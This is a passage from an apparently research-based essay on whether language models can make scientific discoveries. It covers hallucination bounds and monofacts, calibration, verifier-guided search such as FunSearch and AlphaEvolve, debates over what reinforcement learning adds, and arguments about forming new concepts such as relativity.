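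The results support the predicted direction better than the formula. Without monofacts, the upper bound contains only error terms, yet the model recovered 21.3% of the materials. The bound describes a model that learns from a single sample and generates statements without a prompt. But these models had already learned from a huge body of text whose monofact rate nobody controlled, and their prompts named the elements.

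On the 2025 materials, discoveries also increased in a way the theory does not describe. On held-out materials from the 2024 snapshot, a higher monofact rate led to more unseen answers, and both discoveries and falsehoods became more common, as predicted. On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the answers were unseen at every monofact rate, so a larger share of unseen answers cannot explain the gains in the table. The extra discoveries replaced falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data, since the mix of elements in the 2025 materials was much further from the training mix. Their theorems apply to the distribution that supplied the training data, so they do not predict what happens after such a shift.

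A further experiment tested whether monofacts were just a sign of more varied training data. Every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems, while the monofact rate ranged from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of different systems cannot be the whole explanation. However, keeping the total fixed meant that the other systems appeared more often as the rate rose. At 0%, every system had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 systems had one example and the remaining 1,000 had six. Some of the benefit could have come from the systems with six examples, which may show more clearly how formulas depend on properties.

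Calibration stayed roughly constant across monofact rates when the models were trained on each example once. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second training set three or five times, calibration error increased with the monofact rate and the increase in discoveries disappeared. The theory predicts that miscalibration weakens the link between the monofact rate and discoveries. But a model trained on a monofact five times has also had more chance to memorise it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of miscalibration from the effect of repetition.

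Monofacts from one field sometimes helped in the other. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on both materials and genomics examples, the models generally made more materials discoveries as the genomics monofact rate rose, though not at every step. Models trained only on genomics did much worse on materials, and their monofact rate made no clear difference.

The discovery rates are conservative because they count only exact matches, and another material or DNA edit might also meet the requirements. Some of the "hallucinations" may be correct answers that nobody has recorded. But a formula that entered the database in 2025 may have appeared in print earlier, so the models could have seen it before the test. Before fine-tuning, both models assigned lower probability to the test materials than to the training materials, which is some evidence against memorisation. The test also supplied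 a specific question with a known answer, whereas a scientist has to decide which material to look for and then find out whether it exists.

### Calibration after further training

The bounds are most informative for well-calibrated models, and there is good evidence that base models are well calibrated on short answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from a range of models and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They then checked whether the most common answer's share of the 50 matched how often such answers were correct. Nearly all the base models, including small ones, passed this test when they answered without reasoning first.

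Their explanation is that miscalibration leaves room to improve the training loss. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but they are right only 60% of the time, it can reduce its loss by lowering that probability. It can only do this if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. A model that works through a hard problem usually can't, and base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. Many models trained further as assistants were overconfident. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning.

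These studies measure confidence in answers to questions, whereas Kalai and Vempala compare a model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in real text. Even so, the studies make it risky to apply the bounds to current reasoning models. In the worked example, miscalibration of 0.3 would raise the upper limit on discovery from 0.02 to 0.05 and reduce the lower limit to zero. A miscalibrated model could therefore discover nothing, or more than the monofact rate suggests.

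Further training can also discourage guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing, and propose giving credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately. A model that withheld every uncertain statement would produce fewer falsehoods, but it would also withhold the frontier candidates, including any discoveries among them. It could instead present these candidates as conjectures.

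If no candidate has more than a 10% chance of being true given the training data, even a model that always chose the best candidates would produce at least nine falsehoods per discovery on average, whether or not it was calibrated. That ratio is practical if a verifier can easily reject the falsehoods, but much less practical if each candidate needs months of laboratory work.

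## How search, checking and reinforcement learning reach improbable answers

A model that rarely produces a correct answer can still be useful if someone can draw many samples and tell which one is right. The number of samples needed depends mostly on when the checking happens. It grows exponentially with the number of difficult steps if a verifier checks only finished answers, but only in proportion to the number of steps if the verifier can check each one.

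### Checking answers and checking steps

If each sample is correct with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k samples is, as before, 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. To make this equal to c, one needs

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / s

If each independent sample has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the answer, a 95% chance of getting it at least once requires k ≈ −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million samples.

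Now suppose the answer is this rare because it takes six steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.1. If a verifier can check every step, the model can retry the first until it is right, keep it, and move on to the second. Each step takes ten attempts on average, so the whole answer takes about 60. Just over 100 attempts give a 95% chance of finishing, and each attempt covers one step instead of six. With step-by-step checking, n steps of probability p take n/p attempts on average, compared with 1/pⁿ attempts at the complete answer without it. The verifier rejects each error before a later step can depend on it, so errors don't compound.

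This reduction requires a verifier that can identify steps leading towards the answer, which is harder than identifying valid ones. A proof checker accepts any valid inference, whether or not it helps. Suppose half of the model's proposed steps are valid, but only a tenth are both valid and useful. If the checker rejects only invalid steps, one in five accepted steps is useful, so all six steps are useful in an average of one in 15,625 chains. Each chain takes about 12 proposals, so success takes an average of nearly 190,000 proposals instead of 60.

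A verifier for rare answers must also be very strict. If one sample in a million is right and the verifier accepts one wrong sample in a thousand, only about one accepted answer in a thousand is right. For half to be right, the verifier must accept only about one wrong sample in a million. Exact calculations and proof checkers can meet this standard, but a test suite with gaps may not.

### Evolutionary search with a language model

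Some problems have no obvious sequence of steps to check, but a score can show whether one attempt is better than another. Evolutionary search uses this score to keep partial progress. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described an early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in *Nature* in 2024. A language model proposed changes to a short program, and a computer scored the results.

One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lie on a line (lines wrap around at the edges). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can verify the set by checking its 130,816 pairs.

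AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, a fixed piece of code that runs a program and gives it a numerical score.
2. The system puts some of the better programs into a language model's prompt, along with any expert advice from the user.
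3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting points for the next round.

The model needs to make a one-in-a-hundred improvement only once, because later rounds build on it. The score therefore has the same role as the step-by-step verifier in the calculation above.

FunSearch used millions of samples from small models to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines. Its first published results, in 2025, included a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. The 48-multiplication method is easy to verify exactly by comparing 4,096 coefficients.

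Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and beat it on several. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. On one inequality problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars. On a harder geometry problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the stronger model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

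In most of these experiments, the evolved programs were themselves search procedures. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and could examine millions of candidates. The language model therefore only had to write a program that could find the record-breaking object, and did not have to give the object itself any appreciable probability. Such a program may combine familiar techniques. Metaprogramming helped GPT-5.4 with Brainfuck in a similar way.

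The combined system reached results that were missing from the literature, across many problems and with little expert supervision of each, even if ordinary numerical search deserves much of the credit. Georgiev and colleagues accept that specialists could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods.

The method works best when the score rises gradually as programs improve. If the evaluator can report only "solved" or "unsolved", an almost correct program gets the same score as a hopeless one, so the search has no guidance until it finds a complete solution. Incomplete tests can also let wrong answers through. For example, if the evaluator tests an inequality only at certain points, the search may find a function that satisfies it at those points but violates it elsewhere.

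In AlphaEvolve, people design the search loop and the model only proposes candidates. Later systems give more of the work to the model. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an autonomous agent run the search while a verifier scores the results, and periodically clears the agent's context to save money and encourage new ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) identifies a shortage of good ideas as a bottleneck in broader scientific fields and adds a research stage before the coding. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to search for matrices with as many ones as possible but without a forbidden pattern. It contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, which also trains the model's weights on the problem being solved.

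### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning also relies on sampling and a verifier, but it changes the model, so that a success on one problem can make successes on others more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, often 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes

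Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a correct answer. Reinforcement learning therefore needs some successes to begin with, and researchers disagree about whether it can enable a model to do things it couldn't do before.

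### The case that it only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning cannot expand a model's reasoning capacity, at least with the methods of 2025. The main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. The paper compares several open models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

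Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME 2024. The programming results showed the same trend, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

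The second piece of evidence comes from perplexity. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from a base model and 16 from its trained version, then measured the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more predictable solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

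That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The test covered only two problems, and low perplexity does not establish that a model can find a solution, because a solution's perplexity can be low even if it depends on one very improbable step. Wu and colleagues took solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to problems from a mathematical olympiad set, and computed their perplexity under a small model trained with reinforcement learning. The average was no higher for problems that the small model had not solved but its base model had (1.25) than for problems that the small model had solved (1.28).

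The pass@k curves are better evidence, but they show only the effects of particular training methods. Yue and colleagues found that the curve of a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a process known as distillation, stayed above the base model's throughout. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the problems with 256 attempts and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%, although the reinforcement-learning model was ahead with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%). The loss of range therefore comes from this kind of reward training, not from the problems it used.

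### Longer training

In an early reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks. To keep its answers varied, they penalised departures from a reference copy of the model and periodically updated that copy, among other measures. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

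Wu and colleagues, who included four of ProRL's eight authors, later tested two versions of this model on about 3,400 questions, making 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the model reached 100% both before and after training. On a few other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, the first version kept an advantage over its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

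Some of these gains and losses are probably chance. If both models have a success rate of 1/k on a question, each has about a 63% chance of solving it in k attempts, so 23% of such questions would look like gains and another 23% like losses. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains. ProRL's claim that training can extend the range of questions a model can solve holds for some tasks, but overall this model could solve fewer questions after training.

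### Learning to combine functions by reward

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that standard benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities. A base model that already solves most problems within k attempts has little incentive to learn anything new, and an average over easy and hard problems can hide progress on the hard ones. They therefore built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, using 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names such as func_16.

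A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned through fine-tuning what individual string functions did. It then trained with reinforcement learning only on compositions of two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), with no definitions and a reward only for the correct final string. On functions that had not appeared in this second stage, its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% for compositions of three and from 1% to 15% for compositions of four.

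Reinforcement learning and practice in composition were both necessary in this experiment. When the second stage rewarded the model only for applying single functions, accuracy on three-function problems stayed close to zero. When the model trained on its own correct solutions to two-function problems without reinforcement learning, its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%. The ability to compose functions also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, if the model had first learned the game's basic skills.

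The model had learned something that works on longer problems, though imperfectly. It solved 64% of two-function problems, which implies 80% accuracy per function if errors are independent. At that rate it would have solved 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems. It solved fewer, so steps became less reliable in longer chains, as they did with the string operations of Liang and colleagues.

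### When reinforcement learning finds a combination

Not all later experiments agree with this result. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to solve chains of algebra problems to chains of three to five, if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% when reinforcement learning was applied directly. It reached 40% to 48% with supervised practice in composition, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%, with half the training budget.

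Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation based on two measurements that one can make before training: whether a model can perform each basic operation, and whether it ever samples a complete solution. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly. They then received 0, 100 or 300 examples that combined the two, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 150 new combined problems that they solved:

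| Model | Combined examples | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 64 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
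| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 7% | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 53% | 87% | 97% |

Being able to perform each operation separately was not enough for either Qwen model to combine them. With 100 combined examples, both models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then increased their success at both one attempt and 64. With 300 examples, Qwen3-1.7B had little left to gain at 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning mostly improved its success at one, as Yue and colleagues observed on standard benchmarks.

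Gemma learned the combination without any examples of it. Before reinforcement learning, according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one attempt in 21,000. At that rate, a test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each would produce no successes about 64% of the time. The test behind the zero in the table was therefore too small to reliably detect Gemma's low success rate, and a few successes in training were enough to start learning.

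The Llama model in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues probably also had some initial ability to build on, since it could solve some problems with two functions even after training only on single functions. The model in *Select and Improve* may have had none. This would reconcile the two results, but Qu tested only small models on one artificial task. The experiments also do not establish that knowing the basic operations predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

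Practice on combinations seems to matter at larger scales too. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that needed both at once. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. The structure of the combination also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models solving Countdown problems could handle arrangements of operations absent from training, but had persistent trouble with expressions nested deeply on the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)).

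### A test on older benchmarks

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on SCAN and COGS, where earlier networks had done poorly, and on two tasks that involve translating questions into database queries. GRPO did better throughout. For Llama, a simple right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy on SCAN's longer commands from 11.9% to 18.5%, and a reward that also gave credit for correct parts and structure raised it to 23.4%. On COGS, the gain from the simple reward was smaller, from 81.1% to 83.9%.

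They also measured success with several attempts, on SCAN's longer commands and on the hardest version of CFQ, one of the database tasks:

| Task and training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, supervised | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| SCAN, simple reward | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| SCAN, detailed reward | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| CFQ, supervised | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
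| CFQ, simple reward | 81.6% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| CFQ, detailed reward | 83.4% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

When the models were given ten attempts, the advantage of reinforcement learning almost disappeared. The supervised models could already produce most of the correct combinations, but ranked them below wrong answers. Fu and Liu also found that the supervised models' mistakes contained more sequences common in the training data, so reinforcement learning worked partly by weakening the tendency to repeat familiar patterns.

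The models had a supervised warm-up and already succeeded fairly often, so this is compositional improvement by sharpening, consistent with the other experiments. Ten attempts are too few to show either model's limits. On SCAN, every method left about three quarters of the longer commands unsolved.

### What counts as new

Both sides can be right because they use "new" differently. The base model gives every text some probability, so its formal support already contains any solution that training could produce. But reinforcement learning can bring a solution into the model's effective support, the texts likely enough to appear in practice, just by raising its probability.

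The standard training objective makes this clear. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of 1/β times the divergence from the base model. If q(y | x) is the base model's probability for answer y to question x, and R is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best possible model is

π(y | x) = q(y | x) e^(βR) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. With β = 14, a correct answer with a probability of one in a million rises to about 55%. The trained model has only reweighted what the base model could already produce, yet a result that took about a million attempts now takes about two.

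The formula describes the ideal end point, which training can reach only if some sampled answers earn a reward. When full solutions are too rare for that, practising on shorter problems that use the same steps can help. Suppose a solution needs six steps, each with a probability of 0.1. Sampling would produce it about once in a million attempts, but would solve a two-step problem once in a hundred, often enough to learn from. If practice on two-step problems raises the probability of each step to 0.8, and the steps stay as reliable in a longer chain, the six-step solution has a probability of 26%, though the model never solved such a problem in training. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that this does happen, with some loss of reliability at each added step.

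Training may still fail when the solution needs an unfamiliar strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models learned to combine programming skills in new ways but solved almost no problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

### Problems without a verifier

If nobody can check the answers, more samples only give a longer list of candidates. A common substitute for checking is a majority vote among the samples, which works when the right answer is also the most probable one. It fails when the right answer is rare, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples loses to any mistake that appears twice.

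A second language model can act as the judge. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If one sample in a thousand is right, only about 2% of the accepted answers are right, and drawing more samples does not change that proportion. Requiring three judges with independent errors to all accept an answer would raise it to 89%, but models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Reinforcement learning against such a judge could make the problem worse, because it would reward any answer the judge accepts, right or wrong.

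In the empirical sciences, the verifier is often an experiment, so the number of experiments needed per discovery depends on how many false candidates a system produces for each true one. In mathematics, a proof can sometimes provide the check that an evaluator cannot. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about finite geometries, but its evaluator could score only particular cases. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction always works, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

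Other judgements cannot be checked automatically. A computer can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition was worth introducing. That may become clear only after people have used the definition for years.

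## Whether a model can form concepts its training text lacks

The successful systems described so far mostly combined concepts that their training text or prompts already contained. Some discoveries seem to need a concept or an axiom that the text lacks. Misra claims that a model trained on old physics could never reach relativity. His claim depends on the difference between combining existing concepts and forming a new one, so relativity is a good case for checking how clear that difference is.

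### What was in print before 1905

When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, most of its ingredients were already in print. Maxwell's equations gave light a definite speed. Michelson and Morley had tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, and had found no effect. Hendrik Lorentz had published a transformation that converts one observer's measurements into those of another observer moving at constant velocity v. For time, it is

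t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where x is the position of an event and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, and a moving clock records eight seconds while ten pass for the observer at rest. Two events one light-second apart with the same t have values of t′ that differ by 0.75 seconds. Anyone with the formula could have calculated these numbers before 1905.

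Physicists had the formula but lacked Einstein's reading of it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that Henri Poincaré had referred to t′ as "fictitious time", while for Einstein it was "time plain and simple". Einstein also reversed the order of the argument by deriving the transformation from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and all of them measure the same speed of light. The theory then needed neither an ether nor a universal time.

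Even this step had precursors. Newton had stated the assumption of absolute time explicitly in 1687, so later physicists could question it, and Poincaré wrote in 1902 that there is no absolute time. The postulate about light contains only words that physicists already used. Special relativity is therefore a new combination of existing vocabulary, but it is also conceptually new in the sense that its postulates contradict Newtonian mechanics and nobody could have deduced them from it.

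### Definitions and axioms

Logic can make the line more precise. If a new term only abbreviates a phrase in old terms, we can replace it with that phrase everywhere, and adding the term lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. We can add negative numbers to arithmetic this way. Let the pair (3, 5) stand for "3 minus 5", and count (a, b) and (c, d) as the same number whenever a + d = b + c. A corpus with pairs and addition but no number below zero therefore contains all the parts of the missing concept, although someone still has to see that this construction is worth making.

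A new axiom adds something that the old theory does not imply, but it may still be a short sentence in the old theory's vocabulary. Hyperbolic geometry, for example, replaces "exactly one parallel passes through a given point" with "more than one does". A model can write that sentence by negating one it has read, even though it can't deduce it from Euclid's axioms. If a theory rests on 20 explicit assumptions, there are about a million ways to choose which to keep, and testing them all would be a laborious but ordinary search. Finding a new axiom is harder when nobody has stated the assumption it replaces, or when it needs mathematics that nobody has developed.

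The line is therefore not sharp. It is more useful to ask how likely a given model is to take the decisive step, and whether anything would indicate that the step was worth taking.

### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes his example from general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He borrows a diagram from one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist makes an intuitive jump from sense experience to axioms, deduces consequences from the axioms, and compares them with experience. He also uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. His argument is roughly this:

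1. Deduction cannot supply axioms, because it starts from them.
2. Induction could not supply the axioms of general relativity, because observation gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory.
3. They came from abduction, which Einstein carried out by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on.
5. Therefore, they cannot make the jump to new axioms.

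The history gives some support to the claim about induction. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass, which determines a body's weight. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers suspected was caused by an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system built to reduce prediction error would have had little error to reduce, and might have accounted for the anomaly by adding Vulcan.

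An error in prediction is only one possible reason to change a theory. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was dissatisfied because Newtonian gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy grants that an AI could find such a conflict in the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, but replies that finding a fault is different from finding a way to fix it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is less optimistic even about finding the fault. It argues that language models have no internal check on consistency and can produce a statement in one context and its negation in another.

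The claim about physical experience is weaker. Einstein recalled that his "happiest thought" was of a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. That is evidence about how he reached the idea, but it does not exclude other routes. Newton's law for a falling body is m_i a = m_g g, where m_i is the inertial mass, m_g the gravitational mass, a the body's acceleration and g the strength of gravity. In a laboratory that falls with acceleration g, the body's acceleration relative to the laboratory is a′ = a − g, so

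m_i a′ = (m_g − m_i) g

If the two masses are equal, a′ is zero and released objects float. A system that handles only symbols could derive this. Einstein then assumed that the equivalence holds for all of physics, including light and clocks. This assumption does not follow from the algebra, but "suppose the same is true of light" is a familiar kind of conjecture.

Zahavy also makes two concessions that narrow his conclusion. The first is that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, require an abductive leap, so a model that solves one has made the leap without a body. The second is that his proposal covers only the physical sciences, because in mathematics the "experience" could be experience of formal systems. New proofs by current models therefore don't directly test the proposal.

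A defender of Zahavy could say that models only appear to perform abduction in such cases. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* gives the example of a model that produces "fire" after "smoke" because the two words often occur together as cause and effect. Such associations explain familiar guesses well, but they would not explain a correct hypothesis that no text had connected with the evidence. Only experiments can show whether models produce such hypotheses. Zahavy offers one historical case and no experiment, which is not enough to establish that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. His suggestion to give AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene could be useful even if simulation is not essential.

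### Felin and Holweg on beliefs that outrun the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a language model paraphrases its training text, and that its answers reflect how often the text repeats a claim. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written until then. If asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would repeat the opposing view of Aristotle, Ptolemy and the thousands of texts that followed them.

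Felin and Holweg argue that people can do better than language models because they can believe something that the available data do not support. They call this "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that flying machines were impossible because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers still believed that flight was possible. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to measure how different wings behaved. Their belief led to a causal theory, and the theory led to experiments that produced new data. Felin and Holweg hold that a language model cannot form such a belief or develop and test a theory from it, so it can generate new knowledge only by a fluke.

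The Galileo example is about which theory the imaginary model would endorse, not whether it could form a new concept. Both theories were in its training text, since Copernicus had published his in 1543 and Galileo's *Dialogue* appeared in 1632. The model might well endorse the wrong one by default, but evidence in the prompt can outweigh a strong prior, as the calculation about Bayesian updating showed.

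The data on flight were also less one-sided than the experts' opinions. Birds are heavier than air, and the Wrights studied both how birds turn and the records of the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. Experimenting does not require much belief in success. If an inventor gives flight a 2% chance, and success would be worth 1,000 times the cost of trying, the expected return is 20 times the cost. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, which mixes how likely success seems with how valuable it would be. They admit that they chose the example opportunistically, and many people who held equally unpopular beliefs were wrong.

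Felin and Holweg's claim about experiments was more accurate for the systems of early 2024 than it is now. Systems like AlphaEvolve test their own proposals, although people supply the goal and the evaluator. Felin and Holweg say in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they regard as human.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) provides some direct evidence by comparing language models with dozens of scientists at building theories about where public discourse on race and gender inequality occurs. On two of four tasks, the models' theories predicted the data better than the human theories did. The models were also quicker to abandon a theory when new data arrived. The paper treats this as an advantage, but Felin and Holweg could see it as a weakness, since the Wright brothers succeeded by persisting.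 The paper acknowledges that the models may not have held beliefs at all. Their better predictions also do not show that their theories contained new concepts.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that pointing to differences between human and machine cognition can lead people to underestimate machines. This is a fair criticism of both arguments. A model might reach a new concept by a different route from Einstein or the Wrights, so a test should be based on what the model produces.

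### Training a model on old text

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest that vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, could help answer his question.

In a strict version of this idea, the Einstein test, a committee of experts would secretly choose a past breakthrough and collect the knowledge available before it. Testers would confirm that the system had no access to anything later, then describe the problem that scientists of the time faced, without indicating which clues turned out to matter. The system could request experiments, and a team would supply the results if the experiments had been possible at the time. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent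 to the historical one, or a better one. Requesting experiments would let the system generate new data, which answers part of Felin and Holweg's objection.

Nobody has yet built a vintage model strong enough to make this a fair test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model named TypewriterLM and compared it with others on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. Random guessing would score about 25%.

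| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Size of corpus | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from questions about things that did not exist before the cutoffs. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute, and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap between the two on knowledge tests. They suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. In their experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and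 simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

### GPT-1900 and the puzzles of early modern physics

Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to see how a model with nineteenth-century knowledge would respond to the evidence that led to modern physics. His *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the training of one version. The model learned first from general text, then from physics texts, and then from example questions and answers about physics. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded its reasoning about observations that contradict classical physics.

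The prompts present evidence such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of a metal), the spectrum of a hot black body, or radioactive decay. The model has to explain why the physics it was trained on fails to account for the observations. Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The score has no stated scale or baseline, and it comes from the point in training where the evaluation peaked, so it probably overstates the model's ability. A model can also explain why an old theory fails without proposing the new one.

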